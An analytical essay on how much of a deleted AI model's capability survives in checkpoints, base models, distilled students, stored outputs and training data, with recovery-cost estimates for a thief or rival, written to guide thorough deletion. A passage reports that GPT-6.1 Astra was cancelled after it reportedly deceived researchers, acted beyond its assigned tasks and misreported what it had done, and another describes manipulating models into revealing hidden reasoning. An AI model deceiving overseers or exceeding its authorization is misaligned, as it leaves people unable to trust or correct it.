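The later changes count for less, as they would if the learning rate had fallen in steps. *WSM* (2025) works out this correspondence for several learning-rate decay schedules. The correspondence is approximate because a run with a lower learning rate would have reached different weights and so made different changes.

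The largest published test, with models of up to 200 billion parameters, is *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), by ByteDance Seed, a research group at TikTok's parent company. In the main experiment, the researchers took a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 250 billion tokens twice, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decreasing one. Averages of checkpoints from the constant run performed clearly better than the decreasing run at first, and about as well later on.

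Averaging also raised scores on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1 to 36.6 for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 54.3 to 61.6 for a 100-billion-parameter model.

After only 204 billion tokens, when the weights were still changing quickly, averaging widely spaced checkpoints gave a worse model than using the latest checkpoint alone. Larger models needed wider spacing between checkpoints, about 80 billion tokens for the 100-billion-parameter model and 8 billion for the 13-billion-parameter model. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments exactly because ByteDance Seed had not released the models or the data.

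Deleting most of the checkpoints does not help much. With 15 checkpoints the average was less than one point better than with 3.

Ai2 also averages checkpoints. Its two midtraining runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and their average scored 69.7. The final 32-billion-parameter base model is the average of the last three checkpoints from the long-document stage. Anyone with those three checkpoints could therefore recreate the base model if it were deleted, and could do so exactly with the same software and precision.

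Averaging also matters because an insider can do it. Ten checkpoints of the invented 400-billion-parameter model take up 8 TB, which an ordinary hard disk can read in about 11 hours. The computer can average one weight matrix at a time, so memory is no obstacle. If the checkpoints are 80 billion tokens apart, ten of them cover about the last 5 percent of the run, which takes five days on 10,000 chips. A developer that keeps daily or twice-daily saves from the final week may have all ten.

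### Finishing the invented model from 90 percent of its tokens

Suppose the best surviving file of the invented model is a checkpoint from 13.5 trillion tokens out of 15 trillion. Completing the original plan takes the remaining 1.5 trillion:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 10 percent of the original

The rival's 10,000 chips would need a little over ten days, and the insider's eight chips would need about 36 years. The rival would prefer to have the saved optimizer state as well, but starting without it is only a small disadvantage.

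A rival in a hurry would not need to finish the planned pre-training before midtraining. Ai2 planned 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training for the larger OLMo 3 model but stopped at 5.5 trillion and went on to midtraining. One of its midtraining runs was 1.8 percent as long as pre-training. The same share of 13.5 trillion tokens is 245 billion. Training on that many would use 1.6 percent of the original compute and take the rival's cluster 41 hours. The resulting model would be slightly worse than the original base model, or possibly better if the rival had better data for the skill it wanted.

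Therefore, 10 percent is closer to an upper limit for recovering the base model than to a typical figure. It doesn't include post-training.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out ones the base model already has. If the base model already has them, a thief who takes it needs only a way to bring them out. Otherwise, the thief also has to pay for the reinforcement learning.

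Much of the argument depends on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems, but each in only 10 percent of attempts. Reinforcement learning turns it into a model that solves 60 of the 100 in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the other 40.

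| Attempts per problem | Problems solved by the base model | Problems solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 54 |
| 10 | 52 | 60 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several model families, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but worse when given many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve, and that reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent. They found that distillation, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

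A count of correct answers over many attempts can include lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a problem have about a 63 percent chance of including the right answer. The finding about the solutions themselves is better evidence, because luck doesn't explain a complete line of reasoning.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the improved answers out of base models without changing any weights. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and samples answers in proportion to the results. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

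Power sampling differs from the usual practice of favouring the most likely next token. Suppose a model starts with step A in 60 percent of cases, followed by any of ten equally likely continuations, and with step B in 40 percent, always followed by the same continuation. Raising only the first-step probabilities to the power of 4 and rescaling them increases A's share to 84 percent. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to the same power gives each A answer a weight of 0.06⁴ and the B answer a weight of 0.4⁴, so the model produces the B answer more than 99 percent of the time. Power sampling favours steps that lead to one likely solution over steps that lead to many unlikely ones.

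Karan and Du report that, on single attempts, base models using this method matched and sometimes beat models trained with a leading form of reinforcement learning. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a faster version that did at least as well as the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the original method wastes computation by revising all parts of an answer evenly, since only a few uncertain points make much difference.

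Power sampling looks less useful to a thief in the most recent test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on AIME problems. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.75 percent, compared with 9.58 for ordinary sampling and 13.33 for always choosing the most likely token. On 90 older problems, it scored 10.00 percent, the same as ordinary sampling and below the 11.11 for choosing the most likely token. The share of responses without a final answer nearly doubled, from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. These results come from one small model on hard problems, while *Power-SMC* used easier mathematics tests along with science and programming questions. Power sampling may help only when the base model gets a fair number of answers right without it.

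ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, supports the other side of the dispute. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. On this view, the earlier studies saw no new ability because the training runs they examined were too short or too narrow. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training can go beyond the base model's abilities if the problems come in a planned order.

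OLMo 3 gives this side some support. Ai2 trained the smaller base model directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and its AIME scores improved both with one attempt and with 32. Ai2 also repeated the training with random rewards and found no gain. This control matters because random rewards had improved some other models, probably by bringing out test answers they had memorised. But 32 attempts may be too few to settle this, since the base models in the study by Yue and colleagues overtook the trained ones only after many attempts.

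Short reinforcement learning on mathematics seems mostly to make existing solutions more reliable, while long training on varied tasks can probably add something new. Deleting the base model is necessary whether or not reinforcement learning adds new abilities. The dispute over that question mainly affects how much an insider who can't train the base model could get from it.

### Reliability on long tasks

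For someone planning a deletion, making an existing ability reliable can matter as much as creating it. On the 100-step task described earlier, a finished model that gets 99 percent of steps right succeeds in 37 percent of attempts, while a base model that gets 90 percent right would succeed in about one in 38,000.

That changes if the thief can check each step before going on. With up to three tries per step, the base model gets 99.9 percent of steps right and completes the whole task about 90 percent of the time. Programming often allows such checks, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Laboratory work and intrusions that the victim might notice often don't. A developer should therefore treat the base model as nearly equal to the finished one if a thief could easily check the steps of the dangerous task.

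The mathematics experiments provide little evidence about such tasks, and OLMo 3 does not settle the question either. In the version that answers without long reasoning, a score for using software tools rose only from 58.6 to 58.8 during reinforcement learning, but Ai2 had not included tool use in that stage.

The compute needed for the missing training also varies between models. In OLMo 3, reinforcement learning took about 12 percent of the chip-days in the two tables. DeepSeek reported that post-training its V3.2 model, released in late 2025, took more than a tenth as much compute as pre-training. In 2025 xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the scale of pre-training. If that becomes normal, stealing a base model will save a rival about half the compute, compared with more than four fifths for a model like OLMo 3.

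### GPT-6.1 Astra: a cancelled release and a surviving base model

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's account that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

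OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved in some respects, such as avoiding tasks less often. It fell short on staying within its authorization and on telling users what it had done. OpenAI gave no new release date and reportedly kept the base model for further training.

That is a sensible decision if the fault lies in post-training. The complaint was about the model's conduct, which another round of post-training might correct. The company can discard the version that behaves badly and try again from the base model, whose training used most of the computing for a model like OLMo 3.

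Keeping the base model would defeat a deletion meant to remove dangerous ability. A base model has had little or no training in refusing requests, and it already contains most of the finished model's knowledge. A developer could truthfully say that it had cancelled and deleted the model while still holding the base model, the most expensive file to produce. To remove an ability, the developer has to specify that the deletion covers the base model, the earlier checkpoints it was trained from and every post-trained version made from it.

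### Why developers keep old versions

Old checkpoints have uses beyond recovering from a crash. ByteDance Seed averaged several of them to restart runs that had become unstable, and also used averages to predict how well a model would perform after learning-rate decay. Ai2 started different midtraining experiments from the same pre-trained model. Researchers who study what reinforcement learning adds need the base model for comparison.

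Ai2 tried five candidate data mixes for midtraining, each in a run of 100 billion tokens, and these experiments created more files to delete. The average score across its base-model tests rose from 49.7 for the first mix to 53.1 for the last, so even the first attempt produced a model with most of the final one's ability. A run with extra mathematics and code scored 60.8 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the chosen mix, but Ai2 rejected the experimental mix because it did worse on general knowledge. A rejected experiment can therefore be the strongest surviving version for a particular skill, and it may be in a researcher's folder under a name that no inventory lists.

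Privacy work gives developers another reason to keep checkpoints. TRAILS's *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory* describes a method from the University of Maryland and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems for removing particular data from a trained model. The researchers take a checkpoint C from before the model saw the unwanted data and train it briefly on that data, which gives C′. They then subtract the difference from the final model:

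repaired model = final model − (C′ − C)

If a weight is 0.20 in C, 0.23 in C′ and 0.41 in the final model, the repaired weight is 0.41 minus the difference of 0.03, or 0.38. The method can also scale that difference up or down before subtracting it. In tests with invented biographies and copyrighted books, the repaired models lost the targeted information and still reasoned and conversed well.

So a developer that wants to honour requests to remove personal data has a good reason to keep checkpoints that it would have to destroy to delete the whole model. It also has to keep the unwanted data, or get it again, to calculate C′. TRAILS reports that the method still worked with checkpoints from very early in training, so a developer could reduce the conflict between the two aims by keeping one early checkpoint, which would be of little use to a thief, and deleting the late ones. It would first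 have to confirm that the early checkpoint works for its own model, and that the data it may need to remove came later in the run.

### Recovery cost from earlier versions

The post-training figures below assume that the invented model's stages use chip time in the same proportions as OLMo 3's. On that assumption, post-training adds about 17 percent to the base model's chip time, or 18 days on the rival's cluster. The percentages below are shares of the total chip time for the base model and post-training combined.

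| What survives | Insider with one server | Rival with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint at 90 percent of the tokens | A usable but weaker base model | About 19 days (16 percent), with a short decay |
| Several checkpoints from before the decay | Roughly a finished base model, by averaging | About 18 days (15 percent), or 19 to 20 with midtraining |
| The base model | Its knowledge, with less reliable reasoning | About 18 days (15 percent) |
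| The version after preference tuning | Most of the finished model's ability, at no cost | 3 to 14 days (2 to 12 percent) |

If the original developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the rival would need about 104 days to turn the base model into the finished one, which is half the total training time.

The insider would have to compress any of these files to 4 bits to run them on one server. Power sampling could improve the base model's answers, but in the settings used in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* it generates up to about 40 times as much text for each answer. The insider would do much better with a version that has been trained on examples of reasoning. In OLMo 3, that version scored 66.2 on AIME 2025 before any preference tuning or reinforcement learning, compared with 78.1 for the final model.

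The rival can use any of the files, and how much it saves depends mostly on how much pre-training had been done when the surviving file was saved. If the developer has time to delete only some files before an intruder returns, it should start with the late post-training versions, which both actors can use immediately, and then delete the base model and the checkpoints from the last weeks of pre-training.

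## Distilled students and stored outputs: Llama 4 Behemoth and its students

Every leftover covered so far contains the deleted model's weights or changes made to them. A distilled student is a separate network trained on its teacher's outputs, whereas a quantized copy keeps the original network. Deleting the teacher does not affect the student or any stored outputs used to train it.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and previewed a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes Behemoth as the teacher of the smaller models and says Meta had not yet released it because it was still training. A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Behemoth never came out. Lockwood's *Llama 4*, a page on a personal website, attributes this to poor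 performance.

Meta has not announced that it deleted Behemoth, but the public is in much the same position as if the model had been deleted, because anyone can download the students while the teacher is unavailable.

### How much of Behemoth its students kept

All three models are mixtures of experts, so they use only some of their weights, the active ones, to process any given token. The scores below come from the charts Meta published with the announcement.

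| | Behemoth | Maverick | Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | nearly 2 trillion | 400 billion | 109 billion |
| Active weights per token | 288 billion | 17 billion | 17 billion |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 82.2 | 80.5 | 74.3 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 76.1 | 73.4 | 69.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.7 | 69.8 | 57.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.4 | 43.4 | 32.8 |

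Maverick has a fifth as many weights as Behemoth and scores within 2 points of it on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. In programming, Maverick is 6 points behind, which is about an eighth of Behemoth's score. Scout scores a tenth lower than Behemoth on MMLU-Pro and a third lower in programming. As with compressed copies, a general test can make a student look closer to the original than it is.

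These are Meta's own numbers, and Behemoth was unfinished when Meta tested it. The announcement also quotes a chat ranking for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, so not every figure in it describes the files people can download. Meta credits distillation with substantial gains in quality, but it published no scores for a Maverick trained without a teacher, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell how many of Maverick's points came from Behemoth.

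### Matching probabilities and imitating text

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary training, the target is the token that actually came next in the text. The loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce, is

loss on text = −ln q(actual next token)

where q is the student's probability. In distillation, the target is the teacher's whole list of probabilities, p:

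distillation loss = −Σ p(token) × ln q(token)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) includes a temperature in the formula, a number that flattens both lists when it is above 1. The best students in its experiments were trained with the temperature at 1. Developers can also mix the two losses, as Meta did for Maverick, changing the mix during training.

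Suppose the text so far is "The patient had a high" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The last two columns show how strongly each kind of training pushes the student's score for a token up or down.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from the teacher's list | Push if the text has "fever" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| temperature | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
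| pulse | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The distillation loss here is 0.887. It can't fall below 0.802, the value it reaches when the student's list equals the teacher's.

A student that sees only text written by the teacher will find "fever" in 70 percent of cases, "temperature" in 20 percent and "pulse" in 10 percent. Over many cases, the pushes average +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, so the student learns the same thing from the text, but with a lot of noise. Estimating the 0.7 to within about 0.01 takes roughly 2,100 samples, while the teacher's list gives it at once.

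Outsiders normally have only a model's text to work with. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by Nathan Lambert of Ai2, points out that the online interfaces through which companies sell their models don't expose the information needed for matching probabilities. The developer can access that information and may have stored some of the probability lists. Full lists for 50 billion tokens of text would take 20,000 TB, assuming a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 2 bytes per number. Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens at each position would reduce that to about 15 TB. The text alone would take about 200 GB.

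Training a model on another model's text can reproduce enough of its ability to be a concern. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained several existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers from R1. R1, which has 671 billion weights, scored 79.8 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. The student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and the one with 7 billion scored 55.5 percent.

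### What the teacher's answers cost

By the rule of thumb used earlier, Behemoth needed about 576 billion operations per token to produce a target (2 per active weight), and Maverick needed about 102 billion to learn from it (6 per active weight). At those rates, producing the targets takes more than five times as much computation as training the student on them.

Meta avoided most of this computation through codistillation, using the predictions that Behemoth was already making during its own pre-training. It ran Behemoth separately only for text added for the student. If Meta saved those predictions, they are more valuable to a rival than one would expect from their file size, because they hold the results of the part of the process that takes the most computation.

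Busbridge and colleagues work out the same trade-off in general. They recommend distillation when a teacher already exists or will have other uses. If the teacher must also be trained, and only one student is wanted, ordinary training gives a better model for the same total compute. A thief with stored outputs benefits most, because the developer has already paid to train the deleted model that served as the teacher.

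### When a student approaches its teacher

To measure what limits a student, Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Their result has this form:

student's loss = teacher's loss + T × (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᶜ

N is the number of weights in the student and D is the number of tokens it learns from. T depends on how good the teacher is, both absolutely and relative to the student. The other constants were determined from the experiments. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1 percent.

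The expression in brackets shrinks as N and D grow, so a student that is large enough and sees enough text approaches its teacher. Both have to grow, because a small student keeps the A/Nᵃ term however long it trains, and the B/Dᵇ term stops shrinking once the stored outputs run out. In some runs the student did better than its teacher, which can happen because the experiments included teachers smaller than their students.

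Beyond some point, improving the teacher made small students worse, because its predictions became too hard for them to imitate. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. It would protect an exceptionally capable deleted model from thieves who can only train a small student, but a rival developer can avoid the problem by training a larger one.

They also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the developer has enough data and compute. On this evidence, stored outputs speed up a rival's training but don't raise the level it can finally reach. But the experiments measured how well models predict web text, and their largest model had 3 percent as many weights as the invented 400-billion-weight model. They don't show how well a student would learn a rare skill that takes many steps.

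### Abilities that a student never learns

A student can also lack a particular ability altogether. Unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose a skill, tends not to last, because a few steps of fine-tuning bring the skill back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that this happened even when they trained the model to imitate a reference model that had never seen the unwanted material.

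They then trained a new student, with random starting weights, to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model. The student learned the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted abilities. This is probably because an unlearned model still has the skill in its weights but no longer shows it in its outputs. The student starts without the skill and doesn't learn it from those outputs.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a method called UNDO, which partly overwrites a copy of the unlearned model with random noise and then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned original. UNDO also made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP, a set of questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons.

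A developer could use this to remove a skill while keeping the product. It would unlearn the skill, distil the result into a fresh student, and delete the teacher and everything left over from it. The unlearning needs to come before the distillation, because a student trained on answers that display the skill will tend to learn it. Meta describes no unlearning step for Behemoth, so there is no assurance that Scout and Maverick were distilled from a teacher with any skill removed.

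It also matters whether the student starts from fresh weights. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described "subliminal learning", in which a student picked up its teacher's preferences even from lists of numbers, provided that both came from the same base model. Most of those experiments tested preferences and behavior, not skills. Still, if the deleted model's base model survives, a new student trained from it may learn more from the deleted model's harmless-looking outputs than their text contains.

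### What an archive of outputs can and cannot replace

A copy of a finished student can be used immediately, with whatever abilities the student already has. An archive of the teacher's outputs can't be run as a model, but someone can use it to train new students of any size, including larger students than the developer ever made. Once the teacher is deleted, nobody can get its outputs for new prompts.

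*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, lists four ways a developer can use someone else's model. The model can write training examples, supply its step-by-step reasoning, clean up existing data, or grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. After the model is deleted, any examples and reasoning that people saved are as useful as before, but it can no longer clean new data or grade new attempts.

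Deletion also ends on-policy distillation, a newer method that Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) includes among the main ones in current use. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher corrects them token by token. An archive of the teacher's outputs can't do this because it only contains the teacher's continuations of its own text. If a student departs from the teacher's answer once in 200 tokens on average, it has less than one chance in 20,000 of matching it for 2,000 tokens, and after it departs, the archive has no example for it to follow.

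Stored outputs also cover skills unevenly. Suppose a developer has 20 million customer conversations and one in 100,000 touches on the dangerous skill. That gives 200 conversations, and the model probably refused in many of them. Suppose the developer's safety team also tested the skill with 500 tasks and 100 attempts at each. Those transcripts hold 50,000 attempts, perhaps from a version without refusals, with the successes already marked. They may be the most useful outputs a thief could find, and the developer has good reasons to keep them because they document why it deleted the model.

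*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work. Students trained on exact reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, did better than those trained on summaries. Most companies therefore show customers only a summary or nothing, but a developer's internal logs may contain the full traces.

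Some of the archive is on customers' machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI sends the hidden reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block and gets it back with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw that let researchers move such reasoning traces between OpenAI's models. A developer that deletes a model should also destroy the keys to these blocks and make sure none of its remaining models will reveal their contents.

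### The court order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court may stop a developer from deleting its logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. Under the order it had to keep them, along with temporary chats that it had promised not to save. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, as were software customers with a no-retention agreement.

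OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the ones it had saved under the order. A chat that someone deleted in June 2025 could therefore still exist after that date. Meanwhile, the dispute had shifted to who would see the older logs. In November Wang told OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision.

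If OpenAI had decided in the summer of 2025 to delete one of its models and everything the model had written, the order would have stopped it from deleting the writing. The 20 million conversations contain about 20 billion tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per conversation. By coincidence, Interconnects gives the same figure for the worked examples used to train OLMo 3.

The sample would make a much poorer training set than OLMo 3's. It consists of everyday chats from December 2022 to November 2024, mostly from before OpenAI had reasoning models. Court rules also restrict who may see it and for what purpose. But an archive stored by one company can lawfully end up with the other side's lawyers and experts. A developer could reduce this risk by storing outputs from tests of dangerous abilities separately from customer logs, so that an order about the logs doesn't cover them.

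### The distillation disputes of 2026

Rivals may already hold a model's outputs by the time it is deleted. In February 2026, three American companies accused rivals of taking outputs from their models. OpenAI wrote to a House committee on 12 February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google described theft attempts without naming anyone, according to Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese companies and gave the most detail, claiming over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

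The last column of the table applies Interconnects' guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Accuser | Accused | Claimed volume | Tokens, very roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million exchanges | 34 to 85 billion |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | 130 to 325 billion |
| Google | nobody by name | over 100,000 prompts in one campaign | 1 to 2.5 billion |

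In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of sending it almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI said the same month that over 4,000 users had made 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July, but did not say how many succeeded. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* adds that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations.

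The accused companies have said little. Mint found no public response to Anthropic's February claims. In July Moonshot denied that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to restrict Chinese models. The public can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic hasn't published the account data and technical traces it cites, and *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers a later claim, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs.

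The companies allege mainly a breach of contract. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the conduct as a violation of terms of service. American companies do similar things to one another. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

### How much the outputs helped

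Independent experts disagree about the benefit. CNAS considers it significant, arguing that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't go to this trouble for nothing. It also claims that the harvested tokens, even divided among the three companies, exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But split equally, the 150 to 400 billion tokens would give each company only 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data. The shares were also far from equal, and DeepSeek's was less than 6.4 billion.

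Interconnects describes DeepSeek's use as negligible. It says the amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax could noticeably improve a model's post-training but were probably not crucial. Lambert's later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that copied outputs mostly help a model get started in a new field, and that the long process of filtering and reinforcement learning that follows accounts for a growing part of the final result. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which fits the capacity gap. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also considers the effect oversold and thinks Chinese developers would manage without it.

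A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models match the original on some tests without reproducing its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this is no longer reliably true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Settling the question would take two large training runs, one with the copied outputs and one without. CNAS expects the runs to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outsider has the data needed for them.

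The sceptics have the better case on general ability, because reinforcement learning needs the new model's own attempts, which no archive can supply. But even Lambert expects copied outputs to help a great deal with one narrow skill that a rival lacks entirely, and a narrow skill is often the reason for deleting a model.

Deleting the teacher would end such a campaign, but the distiller would keep the outputs it had already copied. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, so a distiller that loses one teacher will probably look for the next best. Martindale describes buying other people's stored conversations as another way to get outputs, one that companies find hard to stop, and a developer has no list of who bought what.

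### Recovery cost from students and stored outputs

| What survives | Insider with one server | Rival with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A finished student | The student's ability, at no cost | The same, and it can train the student further |
| Answers with reasoning traces | A new small student in about nine days | Hours to days of fine-tuning on its own base model, then up to two weeks of reinforcement learning |
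| Final answers only | A weaker small student | A modest saving in post-training |
| Stored probability lists | A somewhat better small student | A head start in training a student of any size |

The insider's server is too small to train the invented model, but it can train a small student. Take an existing public model with 32 billion weights and 6.4 billion tokens of stored reasoning, the amount estimated for R1. Going through the data twice takes

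2 × 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6.4 × 10⁹) = 2.5 × 10²¹ operations

That is 0.007 percent of the original training compute, or about nine days on the insider's eight chips. The full training state needs 448 GB, which fits in a server with 640 GB of chip memory. If DeepSeek's experience carried over, the student would come fairly close to the teacher in subjects the archive covers well. The insider would need some skill in training models, but far less than building one from scratch requires.

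The rival can use a larger student. Fine-tuning its own base model of 400 billion weights on 20 billion tokens would take 0.13 percent of the invented model's training compute, or a little over three hours on its cluster. Using 400 billion tokens, the upper estimate for everything Anthropic says the three companies took, would take 2.7 percent and just under three days. The rival would then have to do its own reinforcement learning, which could take up to 14 days, judging by OLMo 3's proportions.

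These figures hold only if the rival already has a base model as good as the deleted one. Otherwise, it first needs the 104 days of pre-training, and the stored outputs save it only part of the work that follows.

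## Training data, code and staff knowledge: rebuilding GPT-2

Suppose a developer has deleted a model's weights, every model derived from them and every stored output, but still has the training data, the code and the people who did the work. To rebuild the model, it would have to train a new one, starting from random weights. The best-documented example of such a rebuild is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The outsiders who rebuilt it had less to work with than this developer would.

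OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2's design but withheld the training code and WebText, the collection of web pages the model learned from. It also withheld the largest version, with about 1.6 billion parameters, until November 2019, citing the risk of misuse. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

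Gokaslan and Cohen used a short description in OpenAI's paper of how the company chose its data to build a substitute for WebText, called OpenWebText, without the original data. OpenAI had collected pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, and they followed the same rule. Mintlify's *reproducing gpt2* gives the size of OpenWebText as about 8 million documents and 9 billion tokens.

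### What the rebuilds matched

GPT-2's weights are now public, so anyone can compare a rebuild with the original. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was working at Tesla when GPT-2 came out, has rebuilt it repeatedly with code he publishes. Each of his runs in the table used one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

| Training run | Time | Cost | CORE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 (32 Google TPU chips) | 168 hours | about $43,000 | 0.2565 |
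| llm.c, July 2024 | 24 hours | $672 | – |
| nanochat, October 2025 | about 12 hours | about $300 | slightly above GPT-2 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 3.04 hours | about $73 | 0.2585 |
| nanochat, March 2026 | 2.02 hours | about $48 | 0.2571 |

The evidence is weakest for the first rebuild. Morales's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* reports the time and cost but no test scores. Karpathy said his evaluations were not comprehensive, according to *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (Best of AI, 2024), a summary of his write-up.

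Karpathy set a clearer target for nanochat, which was to match GPT-2's score on CORE. CORE averages 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 1. In a comparison quoted by Simon Willison (2026), Karpathy estimates that the cost of matching GPT-2 fell 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The March run listed on GitHub's *nanochat* page beat GPT-2 by only 0.0006, and CORE can be noisy, according to the project's instructions as reproduced by Mintlify. The rebuilds can fairly be said to match GPT-2 on this average, but the claim that they outperform it is weak.

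A rebuilt model can match the original's average score without matching it on every skill. Hugging Face's *gpt2 small fineweb edu 10b* describes a rebuild of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, trained on web pages selected for their educational value. The rebuild scored 43.5 percent on easy science questions, compared with 39.6 for the original. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel, it scored 18.8 percent, compared with 30.9 for the original. The rebuild was trained on only 10 billion tokens, which may explain some of the gap on LAMBADA but can't explain its higher science score.

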